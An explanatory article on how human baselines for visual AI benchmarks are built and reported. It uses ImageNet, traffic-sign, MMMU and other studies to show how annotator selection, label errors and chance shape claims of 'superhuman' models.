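# Human and machine scores on visual benchmarks: what best-annotator and worst-annotator baselines establish

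## What a human score on a visual benchmark is

A visual benchmark is a fixed set of questions about images or videos, each with a recorded answer, that researchers use to measure how well AI systems handle visual material. Each question, together with its image or video and its answer options, is called an item. A typical item might show a kitchen and ask which of four objects stands to the left of the kettle. The systems tested are mostly vision-language models, which take images and text as input and either write an answer or choose one of several texts.

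Papers that introduce a benchmark often report human scores beside the model scores. A human score used for this comparison is called a human baseline. It can be one number or a range. *MMMU* (2023), which covers 30 academic subjects, lists separate scores for its worst, medium and best human expert. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HumanVQA* that claims of "near human" or "superhuman" models often rest on such baselines, though about half of the 101 benchmark reports they audited had none.

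### From a question to a score

To test a model, a program sends it the image, the question and the options, usually with an instruction about the form of the reply. The program then extracts the answer from the reply and compares it with the one that the benchmark counts as correct. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of items. Instead of writing a reply, some models compute how well the image fits each candidate text, and the program takes the best fit as the answer. Other benchmarks offer no options. In *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), each picture conceals a word, an animal or a person. The model describes what it sees, and a program searches the description for the target or an alias from a list fixed in advance.

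The same model can score differently depending on the prompt and how its answers are extracted. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran every model five times on *OmniSpatial*, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, and averaged the results. They also varied the prompt and the extraction method, and GPT-4.1-mini's score ranged from 39.2% to 49.9% on the same items.

The reference answer can be wrong. *11PLUS-BENCH* (2025) is a collection of spatial puzzles from aptitude tests for children of about 11 and over. More than half of the puzzles had no published solution, so three experts worked out the answers. On some of the puzzles that did have official solutions, the experts' answers matched them 94.5% of the time. If the experts were about as accurate on the puzzles without solutions, roughly one in 18 of those reference answers is wrong.

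Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WOVEN*, a benchmark about how scenes change when something happens in them, checked their machine-made answers by having two people answer 250 questions blind. On five questions, both people chose the same option, which differed from the reference answer. The paper treats that 2% as an upper limit on bad answers, but the true share could be somewhat higher because the limit assumes that both people catch every bad one. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three of the authors reviewed 127 questions that models had got wrong, and a majority of them judged 20 to be ambiguous or badly annotated. They had deliberately included many suspect questions in the sample, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such questions are in general.

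A person who answers a faulty item correctly is marked wrong. Even a perfect observer would therefore score below 100% on most benchmarks, and when people score 95%, some of the missing 5% may come from faulty items rather than human mistakes.

### What guessing is worth

The chance level is the average accuracy of random guessing. It is 50% for questions with two options, 25% with four, and 10% with ten. If a benchmark mixes formats, its chance level is the average over all items, so a set that is half yes/no questions and half five-option questions has a chance level of 35%.

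The same raw score means different things at different chance levels. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *p* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. With *k* options per item, the expected score is

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*,

so that *p* = (*s* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*). A score of 75% then corresponds to knowing half of the answers when there are two options, two thirds when there are four, and 72% when there are ten. Real people often rule out one option and hesitate between the others, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it does show why averaging raw scores across formats is a bad idea. Kang and colleagues drew items with two to five options from ten benchmarks, and they cut every item down to two options before pooling the results.

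Adding options has the opposite effect. When *MMMU-Pro* (2024) raised the number of options from four to ten, every model's accuracy dropped. Part of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses and part may come from tempting new options, but the overall drop doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Three jobs for people

Papers tend to use "annotator" for people who do any of three jobs on a benchmark. Some write the reference answers. Some check that the items are solvable and remove the bad ones. Others answer the finished items so that researchers can compare their answers with a model's. Only the answers from this last group make up a human baseline.

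In *MVP-Bench* (Li, Xie and Kan, 2024), a benchmark that pairs ordinary photographs with altered versions of them, different people checked the questions and provided the human scores. Two of the authors reviewed 3,205 machine-written questions and kept the 1,872 that both accepted. Two other people then answered a random fifth of the questions and scored above 90% on every type. Those scores are less surprising given that the review had already removed four questions in ten, including any that the two reviewers found confusing. The same applies to Pu and colleagues, who discarded pictures in which people could not recognise the concealed target before measuring how often people recognise it.

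A human score measures how people perform on items that other people have approved. This filtering is reasonable because a benchmark full of unanswerable items would be useless, but there is usually no matching filter for items that confuse models.

The purpose of the score matters too. According to Kang and colleagues, the human scores that accompanied three of the benchmarks in their study were meant only to show that the tasks were solvable. One competent person with plenty of time is enough to show that. A claim that a model has overtaken people requires scores from a known group of people and some account of how they worked.

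### One set of answers, several scores

When several annotators answer the same items, there are at least five ways to turn their answers into a score. The worst-annotator and best-annotator scores are the lowest and highest individual scores. The mean-annotator score is the average of the individual scores. The majority-vote score is the share of items for which the answer most annotators gave is correct. The any-annotator score is the share of items that at least one annotator answered correctly.

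Take three people, A, B and C, and ten items with two options each. A tick marks a correct answer.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 8 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | 7 |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| Majority vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 9 |
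| Any annotator | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 10 |

The worst score is 7, the mean is 7.3 and the best is 8. The majority vote scores 9 because the three people mostly make mistakes on different items, so the two who are right outvote the one who is wrong. The vote is wrong only on item 10, where C alone is right. The any-annotator score is 10.

A model that averages 8.5 over repeated runs would score above the best person and below the vote. A paper could accurately say either "the model outperforms every human we tested" or "the model remains below the human baseline", depending only on which row it prints.

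The scores of 9 and 10 in the example are composites, which combine different people's answers to different items, and no one person achieved them. Subtotals can also produce composites. Suppose a paper treats items 1 to 6 and items 7 to 10 as two categories and reports the best person's score in each. A and B both have 6 out of 6 in the first category and C has 4 out of 4 in the second, so the "best human" total is 10. The "worst human" total, computed the same way from C's 3 in the first category and B's 1 in the second, is 4. Individual totals range only from 7 to 8, but the composites made from the same answers range from 4 to 10.

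Guessing inflates the any-annotator score. If three people guess on a two-option item, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. With four options, it is 58%. An any-annotator score of 90% on yes/no questions is therefore barely above what guessing would produce. The score is more informative for open answers, since people rarely type the right hidden word by accident.

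Pu and colleagues report an example in which seven people each answered one of two 60-item forms without answer options. Their mean score was 66.4%. The vote was right on 80 of the 120 items (66.7%), and at least one person was right on 107 (89%). Most of the targets were evidently visible to someone, though a typical person missed about a third of them.

The vote scored barely higher than the mean there, unlike in the ten-item example. A vote gets full credit for an item that most people get right and none for an item that most get wrong. Voting therefore helps when errors are few and scattered, but it adds little when most of the group gets many of the same items wrong.

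### Which score the tables print

Published human baselines do not follow one convention:

- Li and colleagues list their two annotators separately and add the average.
- The three people in *11PLUS-BENCH* have individual scores of 72%, 87% and 85% on 402 items.
- Zhang and colleagues put three of their six graduate students on each item and report the majority vote, 92.6%.
- Fan and colleagues report the mean of three people, 92.3% on 990 items.

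Of the last two figures, one is a composite and the other describes a typical person, but both papers label the row only "Human", so the figures look interchangeable. The appendix to *OmniSpatial* also gives an average accuracy of about 89%. That may be the mean of the individual scores, which would put the vote about three or four points higher, but the paper doesn't explain how the two figures are related.

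One set of answers to *11PLUS-BENCH* could give a human score of 72% (worst annotator), 81% (mean), 87% (best annotator), 89% (majority vote) or 95% (any annotator). All three people solved 241 of the 402 items, and exactly two solved another 115, so a majority vote would be right on at least 356 items, or 88.6%. The any-annotator score is an estimate. The three accuracies add up to about 980 correct answers, of which 953 were on items that two or three people solved. That leaves about 27 items that exactly one person solved, so at least one person solved about 383 items, or 95%.

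The mean annotator score is the most suitable human score to compare with an ordinary model score, because both describe how a single attempt tends to go. This holds whether the model's accuracy comes from one run or is averaged over several. A vote among annotators is better compared with a vote over several runs of the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to give a brief reason when their human summary is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. Visual benchmarks could adopt that rule with very little extra work.

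Reporting the worst and best scores is useful because the mean hides the spread between annotators. In Li and colleagues' table, the first annotator scores higher in three of the six columns and the second in the other three, so neither is consistently better. Combining the higher score from each column would describe a hypothetical annotator who outperforms both.

A range alone also doesn't show why people scored as they did. The 72% in the puzzle study could belong to someone with little talent for spatial puzzles, or to someone who hurried. Three other people would have produced a different range, and some of the gap between the highest and lowest scores in any group is luck. People saw each puzzle and all its options in a single composite image. OpenAI's GPT models scored about four points lower on average in that format than when they received every option as a separate picture. Nobody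 tested people with separate pictures, so we don't know whether they would have scored higher too.

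## Why skilled annotators differ: ImageNet and traffic signs

In 2014, two people took the ImageNet classification test after practising for it. One had an error rate of 5.1% and the other 12.0%. The lower figure became known as "human-level performance", and in 2015 a model achieved a lower error rate.

The test used photographs from ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 classes such as "cowboy boot", "restaurant" and "komondor", a breed of dog. Each photograph has one label, the class used as its reference answer. Many photographs show several things but the label names only one, so a person or model may give five answers and gets credit if the label is among them. The top-5 error is the share of photographs without a match. Five random answers would match only 0.5% of the time, so lucky guesses barely affect the error.

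### Two annotators and GoogLeNet

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) ran the human test on a web page that showed one photograph beside a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs for each class. The list grouped related classes together, and the annotator could scroll through or search it before clicking on five classes.

Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that the right class was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two people who had practised. A1 practised on 500 photographs and then classified 1,500 test photographs, while A2 practised on 100 and classified 258. They took about a minute per photograph on average, though some dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes. The paper calls both of them experts, but they had studied the list of classes and had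 no particular expertise in dogs or birds.

The researchers compared both people with GoogLeNet, the neural network that had won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, on the same photographs:

| | A1 (1,500 photographs) | A2 (258 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Only the annotator was right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet was right | 46 | 24 |
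| Both were wrong | 30 | 7 |

A1 scored 1.7 points better than the model, and A2 scored about six points worse. Nearly half of A2's errors came from never considering the right class, so more practice would probably have helped. But A1 and A2 may also have differed in patience or in how much they already knew about animals, and two people are too few to separate these explanations.

Both annotators classified 204 of the photographs. They were both right on 174, A1 alone was right on 19, A2 alone on 6, and neither on 5. Russakovsky and colleagues then considered an "optimistic" human who gets a photograph right whenever at least one of the two annotators did. This human's error rate would be 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

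The optimistic figure is an any-annotator score, expressed as an error rate. Neither person came close to it on these 204 photographs, where A1 made 11 mistakes (5.4%) and A2 made 24 (11.8%). GoogLeNet made 10, slightly fewer than the better annotator, yet the combined figure makes its error rate look twice as high as a human's. The combined figure allows up to ten classes per photograph, five from each person, while GoogLeNet could name only five. It also depends on using the label to choose between the two people's answers, which nobody could do with a new photograph.

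### What the mistakes were

The researchers went through A1's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 errors by hand and estimated their causes. The main ones were:

| Cause | A1 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar species or breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Not thinking of the right class | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example photographs of the class | 4 | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
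| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract depiction | 0 | 6 |

A1's error rate of 5.1% reflects how much one person had learned by the time of the test. Most of the 76 errors came from gaps in knowledge rather than eyesight. A1 couldn't tell similar animals apart in 28 cases and didn't think of a class that was on the list in another 18. If A1 had remembered every class and got those 18 photographs right, the error rate would have been 3.9%. With perfect knowledge of the animals as well, it would have been 2.0%.

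GoogLeNet often missed barely visible objects that people recognise easily from context, even when nothing else in the photograph belonged to any of the 1,000 classes. For example, a person can recognise a quill from a few feathers near someone's hand, because the hand suggests what the object is.

### The claim of 2015

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, combined six neural networks and reached a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet's 100,000 test photographs. The Microsoft team described this as the first result to surpass human-level performance on the benchmark, using annotator A1's error of 5.1% as the human level.

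The gap was less than 0.2 percentage points. On A1's 1,500 photographs, an error rate of 4.94% would mean 74 mistakes, and A1 had made 76. The model's score came from the whole test set and A1's from a sample of it. That probably made little difference to the averages, because GoogLeNet scored about the same on both (6.7% and 6.8%). But a different sample of 1,500 photographs could easily have given A1 a lower error rate than the model.

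The choice of person mattered far more. If A2 had been the human baseline, models would have been "superhuman" by 2014. GoogLeNet was far ahead of A2 on the same photographs, and even the Microsoft team's entry that year had an error rate of 8.06% on the full test set. The optimistic 2.4% baseline comes from the same two people as the other two baselines, and the 2015 model would have needed to halve its errors to match it.

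He and colleagues disclosed most of this. They explained that the 5.1% came from one well-trained annotator, who used a special interface to label a sample of 1,500 photographs. They also warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Even with five guesses per image, their own model missed 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants.

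The 2015 result showed that a model could match a practised person at choosing among 1,000 classes, many of them animals that most people can't name. That doesn't mean the model had outperformed people as a group, and the comparison included no one who knew the animals well.

### An average and a best person for traffic signs

An earlier study, *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), reported both an average and a best human score. It tested people and machines on 43 kinds of German traffic signs, using images cropped from video shot from a moving car. The test set had 12,630 images. People saw each image in its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, and then clicked on the matching sign.

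In the first experiment, 32 people each classified about 400 random images, with each test image assigned to exactly one person. Together they classified 98.84% of the images correctly. This is a composite score, but the random assignment makes it a good estimate of the mean-annotator score. The experiment couldn't identify the best annotator, because someone with a high score might have received easy images.

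The researchers therefore ran a second experiment. Eight people classified the same 500 images from a separate set, and the best of them then classified the whole test set over several sessions, scoring 99.22%. Choosing the person on one set of images and measuring the score on another was sensible, because the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to new images.

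The best machine, a committee of neural networks, scored 99.46%. The second-best machine scored 98.31%, below even the average person. The committee made about 68 mistakes and the best person about 99, while someone with the average human error rate would have made about 147.

More than 70% of the best person's mistakes were on speed limit signs, where the digits are hard to read in small images. The committee scored 99.47% on those signs and the person 98.32%. The person did better on the remaining signs, with roughly 30 mistakes compared with roughly 45 for the committee. The committee scored higher overall because it was much better at speed limit signs, which make up about a third of the images. The person might have scored higher on a test set with fewer small speed limit signs.

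The 12,630 test images also show only 421 physical signs, because each sign appears in 30 images taken as the car approached it. One overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the committee's mistakes. The study's significance test found that the committee's lead over the best person was unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.014), but the test treated every image as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value implies.

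The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which runs the benchmark, now leaves the best person's score off its leaderboard and lists "Human Performance" only as 98.84%. One method with 98.97% therefore ranks above humans, although it would rank below the best person in the study. A later network with 99.71% is above both human scores.

### The 2020 retest of ImageNet

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the ImageNet comparison with more people, more training and better labels. Three of them first reviewed 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 photographs, and marked each as right or wrong. Of the photographs they reviewed from ImageNet's validation set, which has public labels and is normally used for testing, 18% had more than one correct label, and those photographs had 2.3 correct labels on average.

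Multi-label accuracy allows one answer per photograph and counts it as right if it matches any of the photograph's correct labels. This is stricter than the top-5 rule, which allows five answers. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so under the top-5 rule anyone who sees a turtle can name all five without knowing which is correct.

Five of the authors then trained for the test, with special exercises for dogs, monkeys, insects and other difficult groups. They wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes. While working, they could look at 100 examples of each class, compared with 13 for A1 and A2. Each person classified 1,000 photographs from the validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set built by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. The whole task took a median of 36 hours.

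The table gives their multi-label accuracy and that of the best model in the study, in percent. The first three score columns are for the original ImageNet photographs.

| | All classes | Without dogs | Objects only | ImageNetV2, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.9 | 94.2 | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Annotator B | 94.7 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| Annotator C | 96.2 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Annotator D | 95.7 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 94.8 |
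| Annotator E | 97.3 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Best model | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 89.6 |

The best and worst annotators are 5.4 points apart on all classes but only 2.1 points apart on objects. Most of the overall gap comes from animals. Even after long training, the annotators disagreed with the labels much more often on dog breeds than on furniture or tools.

The model's rank against the five people also depends on the mix of classes. Across all classes, it scored above A and B and below the other three. On objects alone, it scored below all five. The sample had one photograph for each class, about 590 of objects and 410 of animals and other organisms, so the scores on organisms can be calculated from the table. They are roughly 85% to 95% for the five people and 96% for the model, so a benchmark with only those classes would have made the model look superhuman.

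The photographs that all the people or all the models missed fit this pattern. All five people missed the same ten, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, including 19 of objects. Only two photographs, both of dogs, were missed by every person and every model.

One reason to be cautious about the human scores is that the people who took the test also decided which labels were correct. They reviewed the labels again after the test because some of their answers named classes that no model had predicted, and they left the labels of only 1,320 of the 2,000 photographs unchanged. As precautions, they couldn't look up their own answers during the review, and they mixed in random model predictions. Memory doesn't explain the result, since D and E had never seen the test photographs before and E got the highest score. But all five shared a guide to borderline cases that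 no model had access to, which may have helped them a little.

Shankar and colleagues report that their five annotators scored 3 to 9 points above the models of early 2015. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic of He and colleagues, because the scoring rule was different and the annotators had prepared much more thoroughly than A1. But it suggests that the "human level" of 2015 was well below what trained people can do. The model scores from 2020 are also out of date, so they don't show how current models would compare with the same five people.

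### When the reference answer is wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues found about five wrong labels among A1's 1,500 photographs, or 0.3%. They inspected by hand only the photographs that A1 or GoogLeNet had missed. With five answers allowed, a wrong label could easily match one of them and escape notice, which may partly explain why later estimates are so much higher.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first put the share of label errors in the ImageNet validation set at 6%. The estimate rose to nearly 20% once experts had also checked photographs that an automatic filter had not flagged. The higher figure includes photographs for which both the given label and another one were correct. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs from scratch. They found that about 12%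 of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs had several correct labels, and 3.8% of the photographs showed nothing from the 1,000 classes.

The way ImageNet was made helps explain this. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the original annotators saw one proposed label for each photograph and confirmed or rejected it, rather than choosing a class themselves. Someone who only has to decide whether "pier" is acceptable may well say yes to a suspension bridge, and Volkov and colleagues found a bridge labeled "pier".

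If a share *w* of the reference answers is wrong, a perfect annotator who gives one answer per item can score at most 1 − *w*. Ambiguous items lower the expected score further, because the annotator has to guess which of several correct answers is the reference answer.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 31,250 photographs from 625 ImageNet classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. The original label was the only correct one for 51.8% of the photographs and one of several correct ones for another 34.4%. A perfect annotator who names one thing that is really in each photograph could therefore match the original label at most 86.2% of the time, and only by choosing the same label as the original whenever several are correct. If the annotator chose at random among 2.3 correct labels, the average from the 2020 retest, the expected score would be about 67%.

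EVA-02, a neural network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 90.1% on the same photographs with the original labels, above the ceiling for a perfect annotator. This is possible because ImageNet's training and test photographs were labeled in the same way. A model that trains on more than a million labeled photographs can learn which object the label tends to name and which mistakes the labels tend to contain, and it earns a point when it reproduces a mistake in the test labels.

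We can estimate how often this happens from the published scores. The new annotators rejected the original label on about a tenth of the photographs and chose other classes instead. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 60% of these, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Some of these matches are probably ordinary mistakes, since similar-looking snakes can fool both the original annotators and a model. But on the photographs where the new annotators replaced the label with a single other class, GPT-4o gave the new answer 38% of the time and EVA-02 only 27%, although EVA-02 was clearly the better classifier on photographs with undisputed labels.

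Correcting the labels therefore helps some models much more than others. In the same study, GPT-4o gained 6.0 points and the open model PaliGemma 2 gained 10.8, while EVA-02 lost 0.1. Volkov and colleagues found a similar pattern on all 1,000 classes, with gains of 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models and at most 1.2 for models trained on ImageNet labels. A person who has never studied ImageNet's labels is at the same disadvantage as GPT-4o, so a human baseline on the original labels will tend to be too low compared with models trained on them.

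The new labels aren't perfect either. In a set of difficult cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the 2026 relabelling, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), an earlier relabelling of the validation set, combined five raters' judgments on each proposed label and left 3,163 photographs without a label. Guo (2026) compared the two relabellings in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, and they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the photographs.

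### Hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

When models do too well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. But a model also counts as wrong when its answer is right and the label is wrong, so the new benchmark keeps mislabelled photographs as well as difficult ones.

Guo measured this with 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. By the 2026 relabelling, 11.1% of the validation photographs with a clear verdict have a wrong label. Among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers get wrong, the share is 61%. The relationship is

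*θ* = *πc*/*f*,

where *π* is the share of wrong labels before filtering, *f* is the share of all photographs that survive the filter, *c* is the share of mislabelled photographs that survive, and *θ* is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. Here *π* is 11.1%, *f* is 3.8% and *θ* is 61%, so *c* is about 21%. By the same reasoning, fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled photographs survive. A mislabelled photograph is about 12 times as likely to end up in the "hard" set.

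In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), expert reviewers examined the mistakes that top models still made on ImageNet and found that roughly half were not real mistakes.

ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of this kind, contains 10,980 images from ImageNet and several related collections. Its builders kept only images that the model CLIP misclassified in all of 324 zoomed crops. Guo estimates that about 36% have a wrong label, with a 95% interval of 32% to 40%. The 2026 relabelling gives 32% for the half that comes from ImageNet. The estimate for the rest is 41%, which is much less certain because it comes from one annotator who could decide on 143 of 200 sampled images. That annotator also missed some wrong labels in a control test, and correcting for this raises the overall estimate to 44%. The benchmark's builders had estimated 14.7%, after removing more than 2,000 images with debatable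 labels.

On the ImageNet half of this benchmark, a perfect annotator could score no more than about 68%. The best of the 103 models that Guo tested scored 62.5%, which is already close to that limit. On the images that do contain an ImageNet class, 13% of the answers this model got credit for named something that wasn't in the picture, and a careful person would have lost those points.

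## Best and worst scores as the ends of a small sample

In the ImageNet and traffic-sign studies, each person classified hundreds or thousands of images. That much work is impractical for most benchmark papers, whose annotators answer a few dozen questions each. With so few questions, luck can move a score by several points, so the top scorer is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

### Ninety students and three scores

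The questions in *MMMU* come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. One asks for the cause of a finding in a breast MRI scan, another for a voltage in a circuit diagram. For the human scores, the researchers recruited 90 college seniors, three in each of 30 subjects, and each student answered the 30 questions in their own subject. The students could consult their textbooks but not the internet, and they had to write out their reasoning. *MMMU* reports scores of 76.2% for the "worst" expert, 82.6% for the "medium" and 88.6% for the "best".

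All three scores are composites of different students' answers. Each score covers all 900 questions, and no student answered more than 30, so each combines answers from at least 30 students. The top score corresponds to 797 correct answers.

The description of the study doesn't explain how the researchers sorted the students into three rows. They most likely ranked the three students in each subject, then pooled the 30 winners, the 30 runners-up and the 30 who came last. Two good reasons support this inference.

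The follow-up benchmark *MMMU-Pro* breaks the human results down by subject for 577 of the 900 questions. In 27 of the 30 subjects, the scores never fall from the low row to the high row. If the order of the students had been arbitrary, that would happen in only about five subjects, or a few more with ties. The three exceptions (art theory, finance and computer science) are small, and a few are expected when the ranking used all 30 questions in each subject and the breakdown uses only some of them.

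The other reason is the width of the range. Without ranking, each row would average 30 arbitrary students, whose good and bad luck would mostly cancel out. The three rows would then typically span about two percentage points, whereas the published rows span more than 12.

Composites don't have to be ranked. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a text benchmark about implied meaning in Slovene, gave each person 50 of its 300 questions. It reports two clearly labelled accuracies, one for individual people and one for six complete sets of answers combined from different people. Both are about 85%.

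### How far luck spreads equal people

Suppose a student has the same probability *p* of answering each question correctly. Over *n* questions, the standard deviation of the student's score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

About two thirds of scores fall within one standard deviation of the average. The average of MMMU's three rows is 82.5%, and for *p* = 0.825 and *n* = 30 the formula gives a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, or about two questions.

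Three equally able students who take the same test will still get different scores by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst is equally far below it. That is 5.9 points here, so the expected worst score is about 76.6% and the expected best is about 88.4%.

These are almost exactly the published figures. Pooling 30 subjects makes the size of the gap more predictable but doesn't shrink it, because the luckiest of the three students in each subject tends to end up in the top row.

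The calculation treats all questions as equally hard, which real questions are not. A question that every student can answer, or that none can, adds no chance variation to their scores. When the probability of success varies between questions, *p*(1 − *p*) must be averaged over all the questions, which gives a smaller value. If the students have a 95% chance on two thirds of the questions and a 57.5% chance on the rest, their expected score is still 82.5%, but the standard deviation falls to 6.1 points.

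| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 76.2 | 82.6 | 88.6 |
| Luck alone, all questions equally hard | 76.6 | 82.5 | 88.4 |
| Luck alone, one third of the questions much harder | 77.3 | 82.5 | 87.7 |

In the extreme case, students would be certain to get 82.5% of the questions right and the rest wrong. Equally able students would score the same, so any gap in scores would reflect a real difference in ability. The truth is somewhere between this case and the first calculation, but the published scores don't show where.

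We can still use the range to estimate how much the students in a subject differ in real ability. A gap of 6.2 points between the middle and either end implies a total standard deviation of about 7.3 points. Variances add, so if luck alone has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, the standard deviation of ability is √(7.3² − 6.9²), or about 2.4 points, which is small enough that it could itself be chance. If the figure for luck is only 6.1 points, the figure for ability is about 4.

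Either way, the students in the top row would probably not repeat their scores, because most of their lead was luck. On 30 new questions of the same kind, the expected average for those 30 students is about 83% or 84%.

The researchers could easily check this with the original answers by picking the best student in each subject using half of the questions and reporting that student's score on the other half. Stallkamp and colleagues took a similar precaution with their best traffic-sign reader.

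### The range widens as more people take part

The expected gap between the best score and the mean grows with the size of the group. Among equally able people, it is 0.85 standard deviations for three people, 1.54 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. The table applies these gaps to a test of 30 equally hard questions on which everyone's true ability is 82.5%. The last row is an exact calculation because the bell curve would put the best score slightly too high, at almost 100%.

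| People tested | Expected worst score | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 88% |
| 10 | 72% | 93% |
| 100 | 64% | 97% |

Everyone in this table has the same ability. A paper that tested a hundred such people could report that human performance ranges from 64% to 97%, while one that tested three could report a range of 77% to 88%. A model that scored 90% would be well within the human range in the first paper but "superhuman" in the second.

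Asking more questions has the opposite effect. With 300 questions per person instead of 30, the standard deviation falls from 6.9 points to 2.2, and the expected best score among three equally able people is about 84%. The range of scores from a small group given long tests can therefore be much more informative than the range from a large group given short ones.

People in real groups also differ in ability. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) used existing data from 17,680 people who had taken the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. The test taker sees 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and, for each one, picks which of four words describes what the person is feeling or thinking. The average score was 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

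Luck explains at most 7.6 of those points, which leaves a standard deviation of nearly 12 for differences between people. Some of that presumably reflects effort rather than skill. The highest score was 100% and the lowest was 11%, or four photographs out of 36. Someone who clicked at random would get nine right on average, and about one random clicker in 30 would get four or fewer. A few dozen such people in the data would therefore be enough to produce a score that low.

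If scores in this population follow a bell curve, the expected best score is about 83% among three people drawn at random and about 93% among ten. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 90% over 100 runs in February 2025, which is above the expected best of three people, below the expected best of ten, and below the actual best of 17,680. These comparisons differ only in how many people took the test. The model's position in the whole distribution is a steadier measure. Its score is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, higher than the scores of roughly nine people in ten.

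### Ninety raters and a task close to guessing

Luck is easiest to see when the task is so hard that most people are nearly guessing. In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people and models whether two people in a conversation already knew each other. They used one 20-second clip from each of 96 pairs, half of them strangers. Every pair was playing the same game, discussing a choice such as whether to be able to fly or to breathe underwater. The topic therefore revealed little, and observers had to rely on how the two people behaved towards each other.

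One group of 94 raters read transcripts, another 94 heard the audio, and 92 watched the video with sound. All lived in the US and signed up through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each rater judged 32 of the 96 pairs, except for 13 in the audio group who completed 29 to 31 because of a technical problem. Each pair received 25 to 35 judgments in each format.

The researchers also tested 26 model setups, nine on text, 12 on audio and five on video, with nearly the same instructions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the average rater, the majority vote and the best model in each format. The last two rows split the best model's result by type of pair.

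| | Text | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 49.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote | 51.0 | 63.5 | 71.9 |
| Best model | 56.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Best model, pairs who knew each other | 20.8 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| Best model, strangers | 91.7 | 93.8 | 91.7 |

In all three formats, the best individual raters scored close to 75%, even for text, where the average rater did no better than chance. These high text scores don't necessarily mean that a few people are unusually good at spotting friends from a transcript.

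But the best of 94 people guessing at random would score nearly as high. On 32 two-choice questions, guessers' scores have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/32), or 8.8 points. The best of 94 guessers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of 50%, so the expected top score is about 72%, or 23 correct answers. The chance that at least one of the 94 gets 24 or more right (75%) is about 28%.

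The top scores in the other formats aren't evidence of exceptional people either. The average video rater scored 60.9%. If all 92 were equally able, the best should have reached about 80% by chance, even allowing for some clips being harder than others, but the actual best score was lower.

Girard and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a statistical model that jointly estimates each rater's ability and each pair's difficulty. The model uses the logit scale, which replaces a probability *p* with the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) so that abilities and difficulties can be added. On this scale, the raters' abilities had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.14, depending on the format, compared with 0.67 to 0.95 for the pairs' difficulties.

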